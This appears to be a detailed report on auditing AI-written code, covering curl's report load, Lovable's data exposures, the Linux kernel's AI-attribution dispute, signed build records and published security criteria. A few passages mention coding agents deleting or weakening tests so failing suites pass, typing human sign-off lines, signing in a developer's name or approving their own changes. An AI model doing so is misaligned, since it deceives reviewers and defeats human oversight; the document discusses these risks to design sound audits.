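*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed pull requests in public GitHub repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people.

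But "human review" here can mean review by the person who instructed the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, this person was the only one to examine the change. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's therefore depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author. For auditing, they should count as the author. The freelancer in the clinic case is not independent of the lookup function just because an agent typed it. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers grew more lenient over time, so the improvement since 2025 may give an incomplete picture.

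curl is a widely used open-source program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, reports in his email *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026 that people still review and approve every contribution, with help from AI review bots. The project merged code from more authors in 2026 than in any earlier year, and Stenberg thinks AI tools gave many of the newcomers the help and confidence they needed.

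In his email *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that some contributors were pasting in long AI-generated explanations, and that he suspected they did not understand the changes their agents had made. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. The limit shortens the queue, but a maintainer still has to read every pull request in it.

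Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that no law requires the curl team to fix flaws. They do it to protect their users and the project's reputation, and a few of them also sell support contracts that include secure releases. The customers who buy these contracts can hold the team to account, which makes them a forum in Bovens's terms. Other curl users benefit from the arrangement but have no such power.

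### When the checkers run out of time

Most of the extra work at curl comes from vulnerability reports rather than new code. Outsiders now use AI to search curl for flaws, including in code that people wrote long before coding agents existed. These reports are themselves a useful check, but they take up the time of the same people who review contributions.

Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that curl's security team of seven received three or four reports a week, and that assessing each one took anywhere from hours to several days. Many were worthless. curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities, and some people submitted whatever an AI system had produced in the hope of a reward. LWN, a news site about open-source software, lists the measures Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four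 reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

The junk reports then largely disappeared, but the workload grew. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. We can't tell how much of this was due to the end of the bounty, since AI models also improved during those months. Better reports take more work, because the team has to fix each real flaw and publish an advisory. According to Stenberg's email *Daniel's week* of 18 September 2026, the project had published 45 CVEs so far that year and had at least 20 more waiting. In May the team had expected 55 for the whole year.

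In October, about ten reports a day came in for several days. If each report takes four hours of somebody's time, the low end of Stenberg's range, the team would have spent about 14 hours a week on reports at the 2025 rate. A full week at ten a day would take 280 hours, or all the working time of seven people with 40-hour weeks. The peak did not last, and only eight reports arrived in one week of November, but a volunteer team can't hire people for the busy weeks.

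Since 26 October, the project has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and only serious ones stay private until they are fixed. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the main maintainers were overloaded and that more people can share the work if they can see it. He accepts that attackers will also see these flaws earlier. The discussion of each minor flaw, including why the team accepted or rejected the report, is now public from the start, which would also help an auditor.

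AI tools can search for flaws much faster than maintainers can judge the results. In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single automated email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that the project had asked to join. Nine days later, according to Stenberg's email *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026, the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs. Another 25 findings arrived in early December, just before a release, and the team put them aside until afterwards. Anthropic had rated them all as low severity, so the delay was probably harmless. But most libraries have neither curl's fame nor its experienced security team.

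### Apps built by people who cannot read code

Lovable, a company founded in 2024, lets people build and publish an app by describing it in a chat. Like the woman who built the healthcare platform, its users can see whether a page looks right, but many cannot read the code behind it. They have no colleague or maintainer to approve the app before it goes online. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports that the company holds users responsible for dealing with security issues before they publish. An app can still go live if its user doesn't do this.

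In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined one such app, an educational tool, and found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the worst was a login check that gave anonymous visitors full access and shut out people who had signed in. The flaw exposed 18,697 user records, including those of 4,538 student accounts. Lovable had featured the app on its showcase page, where it had more than 100,000 views.

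A second case, two months later, concerned Lovable's own platform, and the company describes it in *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). During 2025 Lovable had stopped users from seeing the source code and chat history of other people's public projects, but a faulty platform change in February 2026 undid this. From 3 February to 20 April, any Lovable user with the link to a public project could read its code and the whole conversation in which its owner had built it. That is 76 days, longer than the 48 in The Next Web's headline. Private projects were not affected.

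Outsiders noticed the problem early, and the first report reached Lovable's disclosure programme on 22 February. Several others followed. HackerOne, a company that sorts vulnerability reports for its clients, closed all of them without telling Lovable's security team, because its staff were following Lovable's own outdated documentation, which still described the visible chats as intended. An auditor can fail in the same way if the criteria it checks against are wrong or out of date.

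On 20 April, 57 days after the first report, a researcher described the problem publicly, and Lovable fixed it within two hours. The company initially denied that there had been a breach, as Sifted's *Lovable denies data breach* reported. Two days later, Lovable called that response dismissive and apologetically thanked the researchers.

Lovable does not say whether AI wrote the faulty change, so the case cannot be used to judge the quality of AI-written code. It does show how little users could have done. Many had thought "public" meant other people could visit their finished app, not that strangers could read the conversation behind it. Checking their settings would not have revealed the error, because the settings had not changed.

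Other platforms have similar problems. The security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Axios independently confirmed several cases (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026). Some of the exposure came from tools that made apps public by default, which a reviewer who looked only at the code could have missed.

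Lovable's chat histories are the closest thing these apps have to a record of how they were built. They show what the owner asked for and perhaps which problems the owner noticed, which is more than most pull requests show. They can also contain personal data, which is a good reason to keep them private. Lovable has since closed almost all of its public projects to outsiders, so an auditor would now need permission to read their chat histories.

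## How can an auditor tell where code came from and who vouched for it?

A finished program rarely shows who or what wrote it, so an auditor depends on records kept during development. Those records can identify the person or tool that produced the code and a person who accepted responsibility for it. Either fact can be known without the other. A named developer can vouch for a function that an agent wrote, and a person can write a function by hand and publish it under an untraceable name. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between provenance and answerability.

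### Two lines in a commit message

For much of 2026, the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had a place to record both where code came from and who vouched for it. Contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to the maintainers, who save the accepted ones as commits. Each commit has a message that describes the change and ends with a few standard lines, called tags.

The Linux kernel's rules for AI tools entered its documentation on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, and shipped with version 7.0. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces them to a maintainers' meeting in late 2025, where the developer Sasha Levin promised to write down what people had agreed but did not commit to enforcing it.

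If the freelancer in the clinic case had followed those rules, the commit message might have looked like this (the name is invented):

```
records: add lookup by record number

Return the record that matches a given number, or an
error if there is none. Tests cover both cases.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6
Signed-off-by: Robin Hale <robin@example.org>
```

By adding the last line, contributors certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short legal statement that many open-source projects use to confirm that contributors wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

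The certificate covers the right to contribute the code, not the quality of the code. The duty to review comes from the kernel's policy, and the sign-off line is the same whether Hale studied the function or never opened the file. The line is also ordinary text, so an agent could type it despite the rule. But it does give an auditor a name, and each maintainer who passes the patch on adds another sign-off, so the auditor can follow the chain from the contributor to the main repository.

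The Assisted-by line recorded the code's origin. Its format was the tool, then the model, then any specialised analysis programs the contributor had used, but contributors did not always follow it. In March 2026 a developer searched the kernel's development tree for the tag during a discussion of checkpatch, the script that checks the form of patches. One line read "unnamed:deepseek-v3.2 coccinelle", which does not name the tool. Another read "gkh_clanker_2000", which does not identify a model. It apparently refers to the "clanker" branch where Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, had been using AI to look for bugs.

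### The dispute over the Assisted-by line

On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner (2026), a kernel maintainer, sent the mailing list a patch titled *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. He complained that the kernel's history had become free advertising for AI companies and asked what anyone gained from knowing the model. His patch would have shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), though he preferred to drop disclosure entirely.

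Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruled that a model infringed copyright, or if a model proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw, the developers could find the commits it might have affected. Corbet could not guess whether either use would ever matter. He counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and thought the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

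Enforcement looked difficult. One participant in the thread pointed out that a contributor could deny having used AI, and that there was no definite proof even in an obvious case. Some maintainers were removing the tags themselves, and Jakub Kicinski (2026) had set up a script to delete them automatically.

The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed removing the requirement. Kroah-Hartman objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in the parts of the kernel he maintained. Two developers said they wanted the information to decide how to review a patch. One of them also used it to set priorities, but didn't need it in a tag. David Hildenbrand (2026) found the tag little help in daily work because he couldn't rule out AI use when it was missing, and it didn't show how the contributor had used AI. Someone else asked how much AI help should trigger the tag, since a patch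 produced from a single prompt would get the same label as one the contributor had carefully reviewed.

On 22 July Corbet circulated Brauner's shorter version for approval. In reply, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an agent could easily learn to write "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which records how the contributor used AI without advertising a product. The kernel did not adopt this addition, and by September the documentation called only for "Assisted-by: LLM". Reviewers could still see that an LLM had helped, but the tag could no longer serve either purpose Corbet had recalled.

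At their summit in Prague on 8 October, the maintainers decided to remove even the short tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives the figures behind Levin's proposal. About 10% of 18,533 commits in the test versions of Linux 7.3 had the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the tagging rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing it. The kernel's current documentation no longer mentions the tag but keeps the rule about human sign-off.

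The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is slightly misleading. According to LWN's account of the summit, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and the suggestion was to put this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers would see it while reviewing the patches, but a later auditor would have to match each commit with an archived email, because the cover letter does not become part of the commit.

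### When the tag is missing

The tagged share roughly doubled between July and October, but we can't tell whether developers were using AI more or disclosing it more often. Constantin (2026) suggested in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the tag could settle whether AI had caused an unusually large test version of the kernel. But because so many tags were missing, counting them would have given only a minimum for AI's contribution.

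A missing tag is weak evidence of human authorship. If a share *p* of all commits had AI help, a share *t* carry the tag, and every tag is correct, then the share of untagged commits that had AI help is

(*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

If *t* is 10%, as in Linux 7.3, and we assume *p* is 40%, the result is 0.3 / 0.9, or one in three. An auditor who examined only tagged commits would then miss three-quarters of the AI-assisted ones.

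Other projects have larger gaps. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a dataset of 205 repositories with logged sessions between developers and AI tools. In 117 of these repositories, no commit counted as AI-authored. Some sessions probably never led to a commit, but in others a person may have committed the agent's work under their own name. Developers can also delete tags, as OpenClaw's did.

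People are bad at recognising AI-written code without a tag. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues (2024) in which 28 developers were unreliable at spotting machine-generated code. There may also be no clear answer, since one pull request can combine a person's outline, an agent's functions and tests, and later repairs by hand.

Researchers are also working on automatic detection. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, study how to detect agents' commits that carry no signature. How far an auditor could trust any such detector depends on the mix of code as well as on its error rates. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written commits and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. These rates are invented for the calculation:

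| In 1,000 commits | 100 AI-written | 600 AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 540 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 4% |
| AI-written commits missed | 10 | 60 |

In a project where AI-generated code is rare, a third of the code flagged as AI-generated would be human-written. A detector like this could help an auditor choose which files to read first, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting someone's work.

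### Projects that ban or restrict AI-written code

Rules that depend on origin have the same problem. In April 2026, It's FOSS described two projects with stricter rules than the kernel's. Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, treats such code as "tainted" and accepts it only with written approval from its core developers.

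Neither project can reliably catch contributors who don't admit to using AI. A ban still gives maintainers a reason to refuse openly AI-written code, and honest contributors will follow it. NetBSD's rule also helps auditors, because each exception should leave a document showing who approved it.

Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count. Two large projects that came up in the kernel dispute have less strict rules. One is Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, which Laurent Pinchart (2026) cited. Its contributors must disclose AI use but may not credit an AI tool in the commit, either as a co-author or with an Assisted-by line.

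The policy of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, focuses more on the contributor. Brauner quoted it in the July thread, and Carlos Maiolino (2026), another kernel developer, thought it very reasonable. Contributors must take responsibility for their code and be able to explain why it works the way it does. They may use AI as they would any other tool, after doing the thinking and planning themselves. Anyone who can't show that they understand their contribution may lose the maintainers' trust and eventually be excluded. Unlike a ban, this rule doesn't require maintainers to know whether a contributor used AI, because they can question anyone about their code.

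### What a signed build record proves

Tags in a commit message are easy to change before a project accepts the commit. Cryptographic signatures offer stronger evidence, but they mostly cover a later stage, from the source code in a repository to the package that users download.

Three open projects supply the usual parts. in-toto defines a format for signed statements about software. SLSA, or Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines what a statement about a build should contain and grades how hard it would be to forge. Sigstore handles the signing. For the clinic's library, they could work together like this:

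1. A build service fetches a particular commit. Git identifies the commit by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, so that changing even one character would give a different hash.
2. The service builds the package and computes a hash of that too.
3. It writes an in-toto statement that links the package's hash to the commit, the build instructions and the service itself.
4. The service proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and then signs the statement. A public log, designed so that nobody can quietly alter past entries, records the signature.
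5. The software company downloads the package, computes its hash again and checks the signature. It also checks that the statement names the repository and the build service it expected.

If all the checks pass, the company knows that that service built this package from that commit, and that nobody swapped the file afterwards. The strength of this assurance depends on the SLSA build level. At level 1, a record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted service signs it, and at level 3, the service also keeps the signing keys away from the build steps that the project's developers control.

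After the clinic's breach, the company could have used the signed record to trace its copy of the lookup function to an exact commit, and from there to the freelancer's pull request and the maintainer who merged it. But the record would not have revealed the flaw before the breach, because the function had no permission check and the service packaged it as written. A signature shows that the statement came from the holder of a key or account and that nobody has altered it since, but not that a person understood the change.

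Projects can add signed statements about earlier steps. In an in-toto layout, the project's owner lists the expected steps and who may perform each one. A verifier then checks that each step started from the files the previous step produced. One of these steps could be a code review. The top level of SLSA's separate track for source code requires two trusted people to agree to each change, so a developer working alone can't meet it. A reviewer could still sign for code they haven't read, just as they can approve it on GitHub. An agent that can use a developer's account might also sign in the developer's name.

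A signed claim is still better than an unsigned one. If Hale signed "I read this function and checked who can call it", and the claim turned out to be false, Hale would find it harder to deny having made it.

### Linking code to the decision behind it

An auditor can't learn from a tag or a build record why a piece of code exists. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) presents a system that records the reason for each piece of code as it writes the program. In the paper's example, a program handles seven-day passes. Keeping track of which days a pass covers is one task in the plan, but its code is split across separate places and shares a loop with another task. Someone who reads only the finished program has to work out which lines belong to which task.

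AuditCoder divides the problem into tasks before writing any code. A planning agent gives each task a permanent identifier and a contract, which sets out the inputs the task accepts, the result it must produce and the conditions that must hold. Other agents write the code, and the system assigns every function or other registered piece of code to exactly one task. It records test results and later repairs under the same identifier. When a test fails, the system uses these links to choose which part to rewrite, leaves the rest alone, and undoes the repair if the results do not improve.

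Huang and colleagues tested the system on 200 short programming problems. Using a DeepSeek model, it solved 89% of them, compared with 87% for CodeSim, the strongest of the three comparison systems, so keeping the record did not obviously make the code worse. On average, 97.25% of the final records for the smallest tasks had something in every required field, but this figure does not measure whether the contents were true.

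A separate experiment gives better evidence that the links are useful. Huang and colleagues planted faults in programs for 100 tasks. The system picked out a region to repair in 93 cases, and in 88 of these the region included the part responsible for the fault.

In the clinic case, a record like this could have shown whether the plan ever mentioned permission. If the contract for the lookup task contained only "accept a record number, return the record", an auditor would know that the omission began in the plan, not the coding. If the contract required a permission check, the auditor could look for the code meant to perform it.

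The test problems were small and self-contained, though, and a change to a large existing library would be much harder to divide neatly. A language model also judged whether each part met its contract without running that part separately. The record links code to an agent's plan rather than to a person, so somebody would still have to read the plan and vouch for it.

### Should an audit depend on origin?

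An auditor might do better to ignore where code came from, since this is so often unknown. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, asks whether identifying AI-generated patches even matters if we care only about their quality.

The best argument for recording code's origin is that it changes how people read the code. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, developers told that code was machine-generated searched and verified more, and they got better at repairing it. The study used short fragments in a laboratory, but it supports the kernel reviewers who wanted a signal that code was machine-generated. Knowing the origin could also help an auditor decide what to look for, because AI-written and human-written code seem to fail in different ways, which vary by programming language. If a failure revealed that one version of a model omitted permission checks, a project that had recorded which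 version wrote which code could search for everything else that version wrote.

Some objections to AI-written code are ethical or legal. Pinchart argued in July that generative AI cannot be used ethically in open-source development today, an objection that no test of the code's quality could answer. LPAR argues that because US copyright does not protect purely AI-generated text, the kernel's open-source licence may become unenforceable if nobody can tell which parts a person wrote. This overstates the risk, since the guidance LPAR quotes still allows people to claim their own contributions, and the kernel contains decades of code from before these tools existed. But a project concerned about copyright has a reason to keep track of where its code came from.

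One argument for holding AI-generated and human-written code to the same standard is that the clinic's patients lose their privacy whether an agent or a tired programmer left out the permission check. An auditor can test for one without knowing who wrote the function, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also imposes its duties regardless of how the code was written. And if admitting AI use brings a slower and harsher review, people who hide it gain an advantage over people who follow the rules.

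Labeling code as AI-generated also becomes less informative as AI use spreads, because a label on most of the code would not help a reviewer decide where to look first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that the extra effort a label causes may be acceptable when the label directs attention to occasional generated work. By November, however, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) was reporting numerous AI-assisted fixes in a single test version of the kernel.

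Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in October that developers should understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. That same month he submitted ten patches. According to The New Stack, as quoted by Slashdot, Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction, and he had run the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which operations run. Few people have a better claim to understand the kernel, and he had been open about using AI, but it still took other people to find the bug. The kernel already had one check that did not depend on where code came from. Posch reports that in August Kicinski had described running several AI models on each patch to look for problems.

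On balance, auditors should apply one standard to all code and use its origin, when known, only to decide what to examine first. They should never check code less carefully because it lacks a tag. The kernel's experience supports this, because its tag was too incomplete for auditors to use in deciding which code needed an audit, but it still helped some reviewers.

A single standard can't simply be the old one, though, because the old checks relied on some understanding that may now be missing. A programmer who writes a function by hand has had to think about each line, even if they got it wrong, while someone who accepts an agent's function may not have thought about it at all. The standard therefore needs to require evidence of understanding from everyone, as systemd's policy does. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer, expected newcomers to start with no trust and have to build it up, which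 would be hard on honest beginners. It would be fairer to ask the freelancer who is allowed to call the lookup function and which line stops everyone else, and to do so in a live conversation, since an agent could supply written answers.

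## What principles would the code be checked against, and what would prove they were applied?

An auditor can check AI-written code against requirements for the product, the process that produced it, or the people involved. In the clinic case, "patients can open only their own records" is a requirement for the product, and an auditor can test it by running the software. "Someone other than the author approves every change" concerns the process, so the auditor needs records made at the time. "Whoever submits code understands it" concerns a person, and an auditor can't tell from the software or the records whether it was met.

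### Published criteria

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) groups its practices under four headings: preparing the organisation, protecting software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Most of the practices set requirements for the development process. For example, an organisation should set its criteria for security checks in advance, configure its tools to produce evidence of what they did, and record the problems that reviews find.

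Version 1.2 of the SSDF is a draft from December 2025. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page lists version 1.1 as final. The draft's two new practices cover continuous improvement and reliable updates, not AI-written code. NIST's separate supplement on AI covers the development of AI models.

An auditor could not apply the SSDF as it stands. Booth and colleagues leave each organisation to define terms such as "qualified person" and "well-secured". They also let the organisation choose between having people read the code and having tools analyse it, so a project could follow the practice on code review without anyone reading the code. The practices are meant to suit organisations of any size, but the clinic's freelancer would need them for open-source projects, and Booth and colleagues leave that use to future work.

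OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, writes requirements that are easier to test. Its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) covers web applications. NowSecure's *What OWASP Vulnerabilities in AI Generated Code Mean for Mobile App Security* (2026) describes the ASVS requirements on access control, among others, as granular and testable, so the ASVS is a sensible place to look for a rule about permission checks. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* applies the same approach to systems that contain AI. It has 191 requirements at three levels, from a baseline for every system up to controls for critical infrastructure and regulated industries. An agent wrote part of the clinic's booking product, but the product itself contains no AI, so most of these requirements would not apply to it.

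AISVS also has an appendix on AI-assisted coding, which is closer to our subject. OWASP's *付録 C* is a partly Japanese edition of it, so the wording may differ from the stable English release. At level 1, a person reviews all AI-generated code, the team logs prompts and responses with the matching commit, and agents can't approve or merge their own work. At level 2, automatic scanners check every pull request and block the merge if they find something serious. Only level 3 requires tests to demonstrate security-critical behaviour such as authorisation, and this kind of test is the most likely to catch the clinic's flaw. A health product might reach level 3 because its industry is regulated, but a general-purpose library probably would not.

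The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) joined the discussion on 24 March 2026, when Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, published proposals for vibe coding. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists six:

- AI tools should produce secure code by default.
- Users should demand proof of where a model came from, to guard against hidden backdoors.
- AI should review all code, whoever wrote it.
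- Fixed rules should limit what a program can do, even after an attacker has compromised it.
- Hosting platforms should contain the damage from bad code.
- AI should handle routine security work, such as documentation and tests.

These are mostly goals for toolmakers and hosting companies, and an auditor would have to make them much more specific. For instance, proof of a model's origin does not rule out a backdoor. But the proposal for fixed limits could help people who can't read code. The clinic's database could block every request from the booking product for another patient's record, and an auditor could test this without examining the agent's code.

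### "An agent may not approve its own change"

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has drafted instructions that projects can give to coding agents. *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* includes the instruction "Do not approve your own work", which applies even where the agent has permission to merge. The foundation argues that telling an agent not to publish stops it from publishing. This is too optimistic, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction. OWASP's appendix requires that agents *cannot* approve their own work, which is a better criterion because an auditor can check permissions.

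A testable version might be: "Between 1 June and 30 November, no change written by an agent reached the main branch without approval from a person other than the one who instructed the agent." The auditor could then work through the evidence:

1. Read the repository's rules and each agent's permissions. In a test copy, have an agent open a harmless change and try to approve and merge it.
2. Look in the logs for changes to those rules and for administrators who bypassed them, since the settings in December don't show what the settings were in June.
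3. List every account that agents use, including automations that run under a person's name.
4. For each merged change, compare the author, the person who gave the instructions and the approver.

One merge without the necessary approval is a fail. If the auditor can't tell whether an approver was a person, the verdict should be "not shown" rather than a pass. Gaps in the evidence are easy to create by accident. GitHub keeps audit log entries for only 180 days, so an auditor who started on 1 December could no longer see those from the first three days of June.

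OWASP's appendix bars agents from approving their own output, which, read literally, lets a second agent approve the first one's work. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* rules this out by requiring a human to review and approve AI-generated code. A developer working alone would fail the version above, however careful they were. The clinic's lookup function would pass because the maintainer approved and merged the freelancer's change.

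### "Every record lookup checks permission"

A safer version of the freelancer's function would need to know who is asking as well as the record number:

```
def get_record(caller, number):
    record = database.find(number)
    if not may_read(caller, record):
        raise AccessDenied
    return record
```

The criterion has to specify whether the check belongs in the library or in the product that uses it. For the booking product, the criterion could be "Before returning a patient record in response to any outside request, the product calls `may_read`, which allows only that patient and the staff treating them to read it."

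Static analysis can test the first half. The tool starts from every web address the product answers, follows the calls through the program, and reports any route by which a record could leave without passing through `may_read`. This can expose a route that nobody thought to test. However, the tool only checks whether the program calls `may_read`, so a version of `may_read` that approved every request would pass.

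Hostile tests, which make requests that the product ought to refuse, cover the second half:

| Who asks | Whose record | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Patient A | Returned |
| Patient A | Patient B | Refused |
| Someone not signed in | Patient A | Refused |
| A nurse treating patient A | Patient A | Returned |
| A nurse at an unrelated clinic | Patient A | Refused |

The tests need to include some requests that should succeed, or a product that refused everyone would pass. An auditor can test more cases with property-based testing, one of the methods in OWASP's appendix. The tester states a rule, such as "nobody receives a record they are not allowed to read", and a program generates many combinations of callers and records to look for one that breaks it.

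A single wrongly released record is enough for a fail, and anyone with access to the same version can repeat the request that released it. A pass is weaker evidence, because the analysis tool may miss a call that the program assembles while running, and the tests cover only the kinds of caller that someone thought of. The auditor's report should therefore list the routes and callers the audit covered. For high-risk code, Booth and colleagues suggest formal methods, which use mathematical proof to cover every possible case. Even a proof would depend on someone having correctly specified who may read which records.

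It also matters who writes the tests. OWASP's cheat sheet warns that agents sometimes make a failing test suite pass by deleting or weakening tests, and that tests from the agent that wrote the code provide no independent assurance. It recommends that people write the tests for authorisation by hand. Instructions to the agent are no substitute for such tests. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) offers sample instructions that tell coding assistants to follow ASVS where it applies. These may well improve the code, but finding them in a repository doesn't show an auditor that the agent followed them.

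### "The submitter understood the code"

According to OWASP's cheat sheet, a developer's approval indicates that they have reviewed and understood the change. But an approval doesn't prove that, and understanding leaves no direct trace, so an auditor has to choose a stand-in:

| Stand-in | How someone could produce it without understanding |
|---|---|
| Signed statement | Sign without reading |
| Time spent on the review page | Leave the page open |
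| Written explanation | Ask an agent to write it |
| Edits made during review | Change names or layout |
| Answers to live questions | Study the code just before the interview |
| A small change made without an agent | Get help beforehand, if the task is predictable |

The last two are the best because cheating on them takes most of the effort that understanding the code would. Ibis' *Automated Code and AI*, like systemd's policy, tells contributors to an open-source project to be ready to discuss their changes.

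To make this auditable, we could replace "understood" with something a person can do: "For five changes chosen at random from the past month, the submitter can explain, without an agent, who may call the new code, what happens when a call fails, and which lines enforce this." The auditor would choose the changes on the day of the audit and record the answers. If a developer doesn't understand 30% of their changes, the auditor would pick at least one of those about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), though the developer might still guess the right answers.

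The interview shows what the submitter can explain now, which isn't quite what they understood when they submitted the code, since an honest developer may have forgotten details or a careless one may have studied the code afterwards. Even late study would help the clinic, because somebody could then repair the function. The interview also takes time, so it makes sense only for code where a mistake would be serious.

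### Matching the evidence to the risk

OWASP's rule that a person must review all AI-generated code is clear, but many developers produce too much code to follow it. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes three levels of oversight for banks and other regulated companies:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Change the threshold for approving loans | Update the transfer screen in a banking app | Add a field to an internal log |
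| A person's part | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then approves the release | Approves the release | Steps in only if monitoring finds a problem |
| Evidence of the person's decision | Name, review times, reasons, edits and a signed authorisation | Name and a signed authorisation | None |

All three tiers also require a record of how the system classified the task, a trace of how the agent produced the code, the results of tests and security scans, and monitoring after release. Each task gets its tier from the first of these rules that applies:

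1. If the code affects a function for which the regulator requires human oversight, such as credit approval, it goes to Tier 1.
2. If it affects customers directly, it goes to Tier 2. So does code that affects them indirectly and either involves personal data or can't be safely reversed.
3. If the system has too little confidence in its own ratings, the task goes to Tier 1.
4. If other code links the task to a function covered by the first rule, it goes to Tier 1 when the link is direct and Tier 2 when it isn't.
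5. Everything else goes to Tier 3.

Kang states as a theorem that raising any of a task's risks never reduces the oversight it gets, but the rules as printed contradict this. If the system is unsure about a task that seems purely internal, the third rule sends it to Tier 1. If the same uncertain task affects customers directly, the second rule applies first and sends it to Tier 2, so the riskier task gets less oversight. An easy fix would be to apply every rule and keep the strictest result.

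A harder problem to fix in the clinic case is that Kang rates data sensitivity by whether personal data is present while the agent writes the code. The freelancer's agent needed no real patient records, so a function meant to return them could count as involving no personal data. The library affects customers indirectly at most, and its maintainer could withdraw a bad release. Unless the system was unsure of its ratings, the function would fall into Tier 3 and be released without human approval. The booking product affects patients directly and would get at least Tier 2, but the person approving its release would see passing tests and possibly a clean scan.

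Kang estimates that the tiers would preserve about 91% of the speed of coding agents without such controls. This is a weighted average of assumed values. In the central case, 70% of the work is in Tier 3 at 98% of full speed, 20% in Tier 2 at 85%, and 10% in Tier 1 at 55%:

0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% = 91.1%

Kang has no data from a company using the system, and the result depends heavily on the mix of work. If a small health software firm had 20% of its work in Tier 3, 60% in Tier 2 and 20% in Tier 1, the same formula would give about 82%. That might still be acceptable, but the firm would also need staff to approve the work.

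Kang acknowledges that reviewers get tired and proposes tracking how long they take and how often they change something. But one condition for moving a type of task to a less strict tier is that reviewers reject fewer than 5% of changes, and a reviewer who approves everything meets it automatically. Another condition is at least 20 clean releases in a row. If each release had a one-in-ten chance of a noticeable fault, there would still be a 12% chance of 20 clean ones (0.9²⁰). A missing permission check might go unnoticed until somebody exploited it. The company's compliance staff also have to agree to the move, and much would depend on how closely they looked.

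Other schemes match controls to risk. The US Department of War's *Play* on AI workflows has teams choose an agent's autonomy for each task, as Kang does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has an extension that assesses coding assistants themselves through 20 capabilities. Its controls for the highest-risk systems include third-party validation, whereas all the evidence in Kang's tiers comes from inside the company. Outside validation would matter more for a volunteer project, which has no regulator to inspect such evidence.

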